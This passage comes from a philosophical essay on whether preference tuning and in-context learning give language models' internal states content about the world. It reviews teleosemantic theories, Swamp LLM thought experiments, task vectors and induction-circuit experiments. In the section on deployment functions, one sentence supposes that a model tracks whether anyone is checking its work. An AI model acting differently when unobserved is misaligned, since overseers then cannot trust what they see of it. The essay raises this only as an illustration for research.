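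Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about pretraining. There are far more ways of describing a situation than there are situations, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. Their best example is a network that Li and colleagues trained only on move records from the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues later found directions in its activations that encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square's encoding from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the directions gained the function of tracking the board because doing so helped prediction.

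Othello has fixed rules and a small board, but most text describes things that are less orderly. They therefore expect pretraining to produce such functions only in limited domains. In those domains, preference tuning would add a function to a state that was already about the world. In other domains, the state would have been about text at most, and preference tuning would give it its first content about the world.

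### Can a short round of training matter so much?

Grindrod thinks it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should determine whether a model has content. Pretraining usually takes far more computation, time and money, and it accounts for most of what impresses people. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the pretrained model beat the best earlier results on several language tasks, including those of fine-tuned models. People ask whether language models mean anything because the models perform so well, so he argues that it would be strange if the answer depended on a step that contributes little to that performance.

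He doesn't think pretraining supplies content either. If a model were trained on a large body of text in a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing, it would presumably learn to predict that text well and produce convincing new passages, but its states would have nothing to be about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content does not depend on how impressive the system is. Many simple organisms have states that are about things, and a complicated system could produce impressive output without having such states. Preference tuning may introduce a new standard of success while doing little for a model's abilities.

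The reply seems right, and Dretske's rat supports it. Evolution shaped the rat's visual system over millions of years, while the lever training is brief. Yet on Dretske's account, the lever training gives the rat's state its function. If the amount of training determined what a state is about, no animal's states could gain new content late in life.

A better worry is that tuning may affect only some of the model's states. Suppose raters compared thousands of answers about geography and none about medieval grammar. The model would then have states about capital cities, while its states for medieval grammar would be only about patterns in text, although both kinds formed in the same way and work alike. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this mixed result because they limit their claim to subjects where the tuning emphasised accuracy. They could also say that tuning often works through general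 states. If the geography comparisons strengthened a state that is active when a claim has good support, that state would have the same function when the topic is grammar.

For his own solution, Grindrod argues that a language model's words have meaning in much the same way as names people pick up from others. People can use such a name without being able to identify what it refers to, because other people maintain the practice of using it. On this view, fine-tuning may change what a model writes about Birmingham, but it plays no part in making the word "Birmingham" refer to the city. The account doesn't settle whether fine-tuning changes the content of internal states, since Grindrod doubts that the models have states with the kind of content that minds have.

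### Facts, or what people believe about them

*Teleosemantics* explains what a state represents by its function. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to argue against the idea that language models represent the world. It argues that a pretrained model's features represent statistics about which words appear together, and that fine-tuning then redirects those features towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgements of answers.

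The claim about pretraining has some independent support. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies Millikan's theory to word embeddings, the vectors that simpler language models learn for each word. He argues that these vectors describe the contexts in which words appear.

An imaginary set of 1,000 pairs of answers can test the claim about fine-tuning. In 940 pairs, the raters prefer the true answer. In the other 60, they share a popular mistake and prefer the false one. After tuning, a state V becomes active for whichever answer the raters would prefer. V is then wrong 60 times in 1,000 if it is about which answer is true, but never wrong if it is about which answer people believe.

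The history of selection favours the second reading. In the 60 pairs where the truth differed from what the raters believed, training strengthened V for following the belief. Shea's learning clause also requires an outcome to contribute directly to what the system learns. Approval does that here, whereas truth contributes only by influencing what the raters approve. Stich saw no way to choose between the light and the food in the rat's case. Here the raters' mistakes let us distinguish truth from belief, and the result counts against the view that V is about truth.

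This conclusion depends on where the rewards come from. A program can run a model's code and reward code that works without anyone judging each attempt, although people chose the tests. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Developers train these models on images, language and recorded movements, and at least some of the models' states persist because they help to choose actions that change the world in the intended way. The case that a model's states are about the world is stronger for these models than for a chatbot that learned from people's ratings.

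Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that function-based theories became credible as accounts of animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas language models are selected for producing suitable language. In his view, such a model has only a secondhand connection to the world, through the people who rate it.

Relying on other people's beliefs can't be enough to cause the problem, though. The child who learns about birds in Dretske's early example also relies on what adults believe, and few would conclude that her state is about their beliefs. Unlike a text-only model, she can see the birds, so she can notice when an adult misidentifies one. The model can at most notice that a rater's preference conflicts with other text.

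Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that fine-tuning makes this kind of difference. They say it works much like pretraining, on more specialised data, so a model trained to answer questions still learns which words are most likely to follow. That describes supervised fine-tuning well but fits DPO less well, because the rejected answer may be the more likely one in ordinary text, as "Sydney" was above.

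Hattiangadi and Schoubye also set a higher standard than Coelho Mollo and Millière do. When someone asks a New Yorker how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU, she interprets the question, thinks of possible routes and intends to describe one of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that language models have no such intentions and that their answers therefore mean nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a model understands or intends anything, and in their sense of content, a system's states could have content even if it did none of what the New Yorker does.

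Fine-tuned states need not be only about text, even if fine-tuning makes them out of states that are. Shea's argument against Fodor shows why. Fodor held that people can learn a new concept only by forming and testing hypotheses in terms of concepts they already have. Shea replied that the contents of earlier representations need not explain how a new one develops. Existing states can supply the mechanism that activates a new state without their contents becoming part of its content. In some artificial networks, weight changes produce a new representation through a process that doesn't resemble reasoning from the old ones.

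In the bank's network, for example, R might receive its signals from units that respond to "stolen", "card" and "unauthorised", but that doesn't make R about those three words. Similarly, a state that fine-tuning builds from word statistics could be about capital cities, or about what people believe about them. Shea's argument doesn't settle which, because it only removes a reason for thinking that the state must be about text.

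Truth, belief and word statistics may not be the only candidates. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly or wholly "alien", since its training and its standards of success are so unlike ours. If raters tend to prefer answers that are both accurate and precise in tone, V might track some mixture of the two that people have no word for.

The conference paper adds that a system can deal competently with the world without its states being about the world, at least where understanding is concerned. If so, a model's states could go from being about word statistics to being about human beliefs, and the model could answer questions about Australia better as a result, without any of its states being about Australia. Better answers after fine-tuning would then be poor evidence that the model's states had come to be about the facts.

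### Two models with the same weights

If training history determines the content of a model's states, two models with identical weights could have states with different contents. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and illustrate it with two thought experiments based on Davidson's Swampman, an accidental duplicate of a human being.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a case they call Swamp LLM. A model, M1, is pretrained and tuned in the usual way. A second model, M2, is untrained, but its weights are set at random and by coincidence every one matches the corresponding weight in M1. The two models respond to every prompt in the same way, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that nothing in M2 is about anything. M2 has never had any connection with the world, not even through text. No process has given its states functions either, so nothing makes one of its answers a success and another a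 failure. Even brief fine-tuning would begin to supply both the connection and the functions.

In the Lucky Pre-Training case, M2 is pretrained only on text prediction but happens to end up with the same weights as the fully tuned M1. Its states therefore have only the contents that pretraining can give them. States that are about the world in M1 only because of preference tuning lack that content in M2, even though the two models give the same answers.

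Nobody expects either coincidence to happen, but a milder version is common. Engineers sometimes freeze the early layers of a network and tune only the later ones. A state in a frozen layer then responds to every prompt exactly as it did before. If the later layers have learned to rely on it for accurate answers, fine-tuning has recruited it in Dretske's sense, and its content may have changed even though the weights that produce it have not. Comparing the whole network before and after fine-tuning would show changed weights in the later layers, whereas in Lucky Pre-Training it would show no difference.

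On theories that tie a state's content to what training selected it for, an investigator cannot tell from the weights alone whether fine-tuning has changed that content. The investigator would also need the training records, including the examples, who or what judged the answers, and what they rewarded. Probes and steering would not reveal which of a state's correlated properties training had selected it for.

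Critics see this as a reason to reject historical theories, because M1 and M2 do the same things and a difference in content between them seems to explain nothing about their behaviour. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, reports that such criticism has led some philosophers to develop function-based theories that don't depend on history, but he argues that these theories all face a dilemma.

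Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes offers a defence. The weights and the prompt are enough to make M1 print "Canberra" today, so the content of its state doesn't cause that output. But M1 has weights that lead to "Canberra" partly because the state correlated with the right capital. M2 has such weights by luck, so the two models really do differ in why they are as they are.

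A model's history is also useful for prediction, because nobody can work out from billions of weights how it will answer every question. If we know that raters rewarded accurate answers about geography, we have reason to expect accurate answers to geography questions that nobody has tried. This method would fail in Lucky Pre-Training, since nothing in M2's history suggests that it answers like a tuned model. But such cases don't occur, so history is still a good guide to how a model will answer.

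The complaint still has some force when the purpose is to intervene on a model. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that a good theory of content for networks should help predict the effects of intervening on a state. Holding the same state at zero in M1 and M2 would have identical effects, so what predicts them must be something the models share, such as what activates the state and what the state does next. The historical part of the state's content adds nothing to the prediction.

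### Content that follows use

Some philosophers try to explain what a model's states are about by how people use the model. In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk at a meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Iwan Williams (2026) argues that AI systems are tools and that their functions come from people's purposes. He proposes replacing etiological functions, which depend on causal history as selected functions do, with deployment functions. A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded text prediction.

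Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks can't get functions from anyone's intentions, since the engineers have no beliefs about what the components do. Williams responds with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but he holds that forming them was still a function of the minerals because it contributed to what the Romans wanted the concrete for. Likewise, he argues, a network component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the network's purpose.

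This view allows for error. If a component is supposed to carry information about fraud but doesn't, the system falls short of what people use it for, and the component misrepresents. Williams thinks the view also suits researchers who study the insides of models. They mostly want to know why a model succeeds or fails at its present tasks, and the roles that training once reinforced may be irrelevant to that.

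Content can therefore change without any learning. Suppose the bank stops using its sorter to catch fraud and forwards the messages that activate R to a team that supports distressed customers. Nobody retrains the network, and the same messages activate R. But R now serves its purpose by carrying information about distress, so its errors rise from 100 to 400 in 1,000 on the day the bank changes the forwarding address. If another bank runs a copy of the network to catch fraud, the copy's R is still about fraud. On theories of selected function, R's content has not changed at either bank.

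By the same reasoning, the Swamp LLM would have the same contents as its trained twin as soon as people used both for the same purpose. Williams's theory avoids differences in content that depend only on the distant past, but it introduces some that depend only on the intentions of people outside the system, which are no easier to find by looking at the weights.

The view has other difficulties. A developer may deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, and a user may write fairy tales with it. By Williams's definition the system then has both functions, and it is unclear whether a state that tracks whether statements are true misrepresents when it does not activate for a statement about a talking wolf. The view is also little help to a researcher who suspects that training left a model with a state that tracks whether anyone is checking its work. If that state contributes nothing to what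 people use the model for, it has no deployment function, although its content might be what the researcher wanted to know.

It also answers a different question from the one Coelho Mollo and Millière asked, which was whether a model's states can be about things independently of human interpretation. Contents that derive from people's purposes are not independent in that way. This hardly matters to the bank, which wants to know how often its sorter gets things wrong, but it matters more to anyone who wants to say what a model's states would be about if nobody were using it.

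### Content from relations among states

According to other theories, a group of states gets its content from the pattern the states form. A map represents a city partly because the distances between points on the map match the distances between places. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether language models represent anything in this way. A structural correspondence is a pairing of internal states with outside things in which relations among the states match relations among the things. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of shared activity matches the layout of the surroundings.

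Abdou and colleagues gave three language models prompts containing colour words and compared the resulting activations with a standard chart of how alike colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, a modest but reliable relationship. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in other models' activations that follow the order of historical events, so a prompt about one event gives a value between those for earlier and later events.

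Williams warns that such findings don't yet show representation. Correspondences are easy to find, because almost any group of things matches some other group under some pairing. For a correspondence to count as representation, the system has to use it, and it has to explain why the system succeeds at its task. A model's colour states might resemble the colours only because both resemble the way people use colour words. If the pattern of word use explains the model's success, the states are about words.

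Theories of this kind imply that one small fine-tune could change the contents of many states together, or of none. For example, a model might have four states at the corners of a square in its activations, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise. The word "north" activates state 1, "east" state 2, "south" state 3 and "west" state 4. When asked which way someone faces after turning right from north, the model moves one corner clockwise, from state 1 to state 2, and answers "east".

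Suppose fine-tuning makes the square twice as large and the later layers adjust. The activations have changed a great deal, but the contents of the four states have not, because every relation among the states is the same and the model uses them as before.

Now suppose instead that fine-tuning changes only the links between words and states, so that "north" goes with state 2, "east" with 3, "south" with 4 and "west" with 1, for both questions and answers. The model still moves one corner clockwise and gives the same answers, but all four states are now about different directions. Nobody could detect the eight changed links by comparing the square before and after, because four pairings of corners with directions keep the clockwise order and the square fits them all equally well.

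If fine-tuning changed only the links from questions to states, the model would start at state 2 when asked about north, move to state 3 and answer "south". It would get all such questions wrong. A theorist could say that the four states have kept their contents and the questions now activate the wrong ones, or that the contents have shifted and the answers no longer fit them. The evidence for Shea's view that representations tend to be gained and lost one at a time doesn't seem to cover states like these, whose contents depend on their places in a pattern.

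Training history matters even here, because a correspondence has to explain success, and something must determine what counts as success. Suppose a model's colour states match both how colours look and how people use colour words. While the model's only task is to predict text, the match with word use is enough to explain its success. Developers then tune it on ratings from people who check its descriptions against photographs. The tuning might not move the colour states, but the match with how colours look would now help explain the model's success. If so, the states would have come to be about colours, even though comparing their positions before and after tuning would show no change.

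## What changes inside a model when it learns from its prompt?

The changes of content considered so far all began with a change to a network's weights or to how people use it. In-context learning changes neither, so whatever a model learns from the examples in a prompt must be in its activations.

### How examples reach the answer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that compute a set of activations for each word of the prompt, layer by layer. Each attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every word. It compares the current word's query with the keys of earlier words, and the better a key matches, the more of that word's value the head adds to the current word's activations. The weights determine how a head computes these vectors, but which words match depends on the prompt.

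The best-understood case is how a model continues a repeated sequence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, gives the example A B C A B, where the model has to predict what follows the second B. A previous-token head copies information about each word into the activations of the next word, so the activations for C record that B came before it. At the second B, an induction head uses this record to attend to C and makes C more likely as the next word. Researchers call this pair of heads an induction circuit. It lets the model learn from the prompt that C follows B without any change to its weights.

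Copying can't explain everything models do with examples. *Beyond Induction Heads*, a 2025 paper, uses a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Spain with Madrid, then asks about Japan. Tokyo does not appear in the prompt, so the model must get the task from the examples and the answer from its weights.

Two papers from 2023 found a compact representation of the task in a model's activations. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed that a model can often perform the task without the examples if it has the query and a single "task vector" computed from them. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a similar vector. They summed those heads' outputs on prompts with examples and added the result to the model's activations on a prompt without any, and the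 model performed the task. The vectors often encoded which words could be answers, but that information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector. Adding two vectors sometimes made a model perform a combination of tasks.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that such vectors form mainly at the colon just before the answer, and that function vectors failed to trigger tasks in Google's Gemma 3 models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses a different method to choose heads, selecting those whose output on a task differs most from their average output on ordinary text. For one task, the two methods had only 2 of 10 heads in common, but the best vector from each set scored the same, so more than one set of heads can carry the information the model needs for a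 task.

It is also unclear how the vectors form. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples. The examples may influence one another before they are summed. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) traced paths through Gemma 2 2B that account for at least 90 per cent of its performance. On some tasks, each example's activations included information from earlier examples, especially the one just before it.

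### Gradient descent in a single pass

On a more ambitious account, a transformer runs a learning algorithm while it reads. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that this algorithm is gradient descent, the procedure engineers use to train networks.

Suppose a prompt contains two examples. The input (1, 0) has the answer 2, and the input (0, 1) has the answer −1. The query is (3, 1). Ordinary training would look for two weights, w₁ and w₂, that predict each answer as w₁ times the first number plus w₂ times the second. Half the summed squared error is

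L = ½[(w₁ − 2)² + (w₂ + 1)²].

If both weights start at zero, the gradient is (−2, 1). One gradient descent step with step size 1 gives the weights (2, −1), so the prediction for the query is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

A linear attention layer, a simplified kind of attention, can compute the same number without having those weights. Each example's input is its key, and its answer is its value. The query (3, 1) matches the first key with a strength of 3 and the second with a strength of 1. The layer multiplies each value by the strength of its match and adds the results, which gives 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. Training gives the same sum, but it combines the examples into weights before applying them to the query.

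Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one linear attention layer can always reproduce one step of gradient descent on a problem of this kind. They average the error over the examples, so a step of 1 here is a step of 2 in their formula. They also trained such layers on a stream of new problems, each with ten examples. The trained weights matched those in the proof, apart from harmless rescaling.

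One step was enough above because the two inputs are at right angles and have length 1. Suppose instead that the examples were (1, 0) with the answer 2 and (1, 1) with the answer 1. The weights (2, −1) fit both, so the right prediction for (3, 1) is still 5. But one step from zero gives the weights (3, 1) and a prediction of 10. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with several layers learned to correct for overlaps like this between inputs and did better than plain gradient descent.

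Ordinary transformers don't use linear attention. They convert the match strengths into shares that add up to 1, so 3 and 1 become about 0.88 and 0.12. With the first pair of examples, the layer's output would be about 1.64 instead of 5.

### Does a large language model do this?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that these results show what a transformer can do rather than what a language model does. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks on the same kind of problem they tested them on, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. The construction in the proof also requires over 99.99 per cent of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero at the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B. LLaMA's actual matrices are far less sparse.

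Their best evidence concerns the order of the examples. In the calculation above, swapping the two examples changes nothing, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its parts. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. The variation was greater than when they fine-tuned the model on the same articles in different orders, even with methods that take the examples a few at a time.

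They also compared the model's ten most likely next words when it had examples in its prompt with those of a copy fine-tuned on the same examples. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists from copies fine-tuned with different settings also mostly differed from each other. Fine-tuning also ran for 200 passes over the examples, while the theory concerns one or a few steps.

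The model classified 42 per cent of news articles correctly after fine-tuning on 8 examples and 69 per cent after fine-tuning on 512. Shen and colleagues describe the second result as comparable to the model's accuracy with only a few examples in its prompt. They suggest that the prompt helps the model identify a task it has already learned.

### A prompt as a temporary weight change

More recently, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a prompt's effect on a layer is the same as the effect of a particular change to the layer's weights. Their result does not assume that the model runs gradient descent on its examples.

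After attention, a transformer multiplies the result by a weight matrix W. Suppose attention produces the vector a for the query on its own and a + d when the examples are in the prompt. To get the same result without the examples, W has to change by an amount ΔW for which ΔW a = W d. The smallest such change is

ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖².

For example, let W be the single row (1, 1). For one query, a is (1, 0) and the examples change it to (3, 1), so the output rises from 1 to 4. The formula gives ΔW = (3, 0), and the changed weights (4, 1) produce 4 from (1, 0). For another query, a is (0, 1) and the examples change it to (1, 1), so the output rises from 1 to 2 and the formula gives ΔW = (0, 1). The first ΔW would not have changed the output for the second query.

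A prompt acts like a different small weight change for each query word, whereas a round of fine-tuning gives one new set of weights for all queries. Dherin and colleagues can combine many of these small changes into one fixed change, but it generally only approximates the prompt's effect. They tested this on a one-layer transformer trained on problems like those of von Oswald and colleagues. Once they had fitted the fixed change to enough queries, it came close to matching the prompt's effect on new ones.

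The model never computes these changes. The theorem also holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it can't by itself show that a model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues also acknowledge that any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. Their experiments are more informative. In a transformer trained on regression problems, the implied weight changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from real fine-tuning on the same examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theory to every position in the prompt and to later layers, but its experiments also cover only simple regression.

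### Recognising a task and learning one

The other main theory of in-context learning, which Xie and colleagues argued for in 2021, is that a pretrained model behaves as if it were using Bayes' rule to infer which of its pretraining tasks the prompt comes from. The rule multiplies each task's prior probability by how well that task predicts the examples in the prompt.

Suppose a prompt pairs countries with cities. From pretraining, the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "name the capital" and 0.4 to "name the largest city". France with Paris fits both tasks equally well, so it leaves these probabilities unchanged. If Turkey with Ankara has a probability of 0.9 under the first task and 0.05 under the second (because people sometimes confuse capitals with largest cities), seeing that pair raises the probability of "name the capital" to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.02), or about 0.96.

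If the examples are independent, this calculation doesn't depend on their order either. The order sensitivity that Shen and colleagues found is therefore as much a problem for the simplest Bayesian account as for the gradient-descent account.

On the Bayesian account, the examples in a prompt select an ability the model gained in pretraining. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition. The model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it learned in pretraining. They distinguish it from task learning, in which the model picks up a new relation between inputs and answers. A model that reads customer messages labelled "fraud" and "billing" can probably recognise the task even if some labels are wrong. If the bank labels its messages 4 and 7 by its own rule, the model has to learn that rule from the examples.

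Pan and colleagues tested three families of language models on a range of classification tasks. Recognition alone gave the models fair performance, but it did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared only as models grew, and it kept improving with more examples in the prompt. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that the stronger the competition, the worse the model was at in-context learning.

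The boundary between learning a new task and recognising a familiar one is not always clear. Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on thousands of regression problems, so the networks already had the general method, but they had not been trained on the particular regression weights behind a new prompt. One could call this learning new weights, or recognising one of infinitely many familiar tasks.

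### Familiar words in a new arrangement

In the tasks so far, a prompt changes what a model does with a word like "France" without giving the word a new role. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations") whether a prompt can also change how a model arranges familiar words in its activations.

The researchers placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving each time to a word directly above, below or beside the current one, and listed the words in order. Llama-3.1-8B saw only this list and had to continue the walk. The researchers measured how much probability it gave to the last word's neighbours on the grid.

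To see how the model arranged the words, they averaged its activations for each word over the most recent 50 words of the list. They then plotted the 16 averages using principal components, the directions in which the averages differ most. The plot showed no grid when the list was short, but once the list was long enough, the grid appeared, with neighbouring words close together. In another version, the researchers placed the words on a ring. Early layers still put "apple" near "orange", as expected from ordinary text, but by layer 26 the two were on opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

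The prompt sometimes added a new arrangement without replacing the one from pretraining. Language models already arrange the days of the week in a circle. Park and colleagues put the seven days on a ring in a scrambled order and gave the model sequences of days that moved between neighbors on that ring. The two largest principal components of the model's internal states still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model followed the new order well when given enough text.

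Park and colleagues also tracked Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between neighbouring words' activations, which is low when those activations are close together. As the list grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise steeply. The researchers took this as a sign that the model first works out the structure and then uses it to predict.

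In a preliminary causal test, researchers changed the first two principal components of the last word's activations to match those of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the change. Changing three components raised this to 68 per cent. These directions therefore have some influence on the model's predictions, though an induction head might produce the same effect. If the change makes the activations for "apple" resemble those for "bird", the head will look up what followed "bird" earlier in the prompt.

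### Map or by-product?

Arditi (2026) argued for this simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, an induction circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Every step in a walk goes to a neighbour, so each such prediction is valid, and the model doesn't need a map.

Arditi repeated the grid experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and switched off different attention heads, out of 1,024 in all.

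| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 chosen at random | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Removing the previous-token heads broke up the grid. Removing the 32 induction heads more than halved the accuracy but left the grid visible in the activations, which suggests that having the grid is not enough for the model to do the task well.

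Arditi also explained how the grid could appear without the model building a map. A previous-token head mixes each word's activations with those of the word before it, which in a walk is always a neighbour. Suppose ten words lie on a ring, and each starts with a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The squared distance between any two words is then 2. If we add half of each neighbour's vector to each word, the distances reflect the ring: the squared distance is 1 between neighbours, 2.5 between words two places apart and 3 between words further apart. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors on a grid, and the grid appeared in the plot after a single round of mixing.

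This account leaves some things unexplained, as Arditi points out. Previous-token heads work from the beginning of the list, but the grid becomes clear only late in the list. The mixing in a real model also happens across many layers and is more complicated than adding one vector to another.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, replied with a harder version of the task, in which the list switched between walks on a grid and walks on a ring. When the two were mixed equally, both shapes appeared in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, in directions at right angles to each other. They argue that simple copying would have blended the two shapes into one. Running Arditi's mixing model on the same lists would help check this, because each word would then mix with its neighbours on both shapes.

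They also copied activations from a grid prompt into the model while it read a ring prompt. This made the model more likely to predict grid neighbours, including pairs that had never occurred together in the ring prompt. But those pairs could have occurred in the grid prompt, so the copied activations might only have contained what induction heads had retrieved from it. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations moved the predictions about 45 per cent of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

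On their account, the energy should fall as the model takes in the structure, but they report that it rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, as the list grew to 1,400 words. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall shape operate together. That may be right, but the evidence for copying is stronger so far.

### Can the model use the arrangement for anything else?

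In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use these arrangements in a new task. They call an arrangement inert if it is present in the activations but has no causal effect on the answer.

The researchers first changed only where the list appeared. Three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B reliably continued the list when it was in their own unfinished reply. They struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to begin a reply before continuing it, even though the arrangement in the activations was at least as clear.

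The researchers then gave the models a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it on the grid. The walk doesn't link these pairs directly, so retrieving what followed a word earlier wouldn't help. The best results on the four-by-four grid were around 40 per cent. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates explicitly, some models passed 75 per cent, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Activations for the same words also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk.

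Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models they checked were nearly perfect when given the coordinates. Stronger models have since replaced these 2025 models, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. The finding about the Gemma models' activations is more lasting, because it shows that a structure can be present in a model's activations without being available for a new task.

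Other prompts may have more far-reaching effects. Arditi cites 2025 work by Yona and colleagues in which examples in a prompt overrode a word's usual meaning and changed the model's behavior.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Models often do better with facts stated in their prompt than with the same facts learned by fine-tuning. The best-known example is the reversal curse, in which a model fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with A. In *The Reversal Curse*, the 2023 paper that named the problem, a small version of GPT-3 with 350 million weights scored 0 per cent on reversed facts after fine-tuning, but between 97 and 100 per cent when the facts were in its prompt.

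Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison more carefully by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material in its prompt and through fine-tuning. One set contained invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. In the reversed test, the model saw a description and had to pick the right name out of four. It was almost always right when the whole set was in its prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, much worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model preferred the names that had come at the end of sentences in training, whatever the description.

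The difference probably arises because attention can search a prompt in either direction. Given the description, an attention head can find the same description earlier in the prompt and fetch the name beside it. Fine-tuning on sentences that begin with the name only trains the model to get from the name to the description.

The gap between fine-tuning and prompting was smaller on other material. Lampinen and colleagues built a large set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with invented ones like "gruds" for dogs. Fine-tuning alone had some success with reversals on this set, perhaps because other facts in it supported the same conclusions. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better for reversals and simple logical inferences. Both methods did poorly when training had included only one fact about a category.

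The researchers also transferred much of the prompt's advantage to the weights. They had a model write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences while the facts were in its prompt, then fine-tuned on these along with the original training data. The result matched or beat in-context learning on many of the tests. Fine-tuning could evidently store the reversed facts once the data included them, so its earlier failures came from what the original sentences trained the model to do.

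## Does learning from a prompt give internal states content?

What a model learns from its prompt lasts no longer than the conversation. Theories of selected function rely on past effects, so it isn't obvious how they could apply to a state that formed a second ago. A defender of these theories could either treat what happens inside the model as it reads the prompt as training in its own right, or trace the new state's content back to pretraining, which gave the model its ability to learn from prompts.

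### Training inside a single pass

In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that in-context learning is equivalent to a virtual form of gradient descent and is therefore "a genuine form of learning", although its results vanish after use. If gradient descent can give a state a function, a prompt should be able to as well.

Their 2025 revision is more cautious, and it makes in-context learning part of an argument about pretraining. They describe pretraining as learning to learn. An outer loop adjusts the weights over many documents, which gives the model an inner loop that adapts to each new document as the model reads it. The model may work out the task from the examples in a prompt and construct an internal objective. Pursuing that objective should then select activation patterns that make suitable answers more likely.

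Coelho Mollo and Millière's example is an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave models a few colour words paired with amounts of red, green and blue light, such as "cyan" with [0, 100, 100]. Whether an answer is right depends on both the colour and how people use the word. In their conclusion, Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the claim to narrow domains, such as text that records the moves of a game.

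They were right to retreat, because the earlier argument relied too heavily on the equivalence. Dherin and colleagues' version of the equivalence holds even for untrained networks, which have learned nothing.

A model that really ran gradient descent on its examples would be a better candidate. Suppose the prompt contains one example, with input 1 and answer 2, and each layer takes one step of gradient descent on a single weight w, starting from zero. With the loss ½(w − 2)² and a step size of ½, w is 1 after the first layer, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third. The error falls from 2 to 1, then to 0.5 and 0.25.

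Each layer corrects the one before it, but the correction doesn't depend on any output of the model. Dretske's rat, by contrast, learned from the food that its presses produced. Shea's definition of a stabilised function also concerns a whole system's outputs and their consequences. The network produces its first output only after the last layer, so the process is more like someone revising a sum in their head before saying the total.

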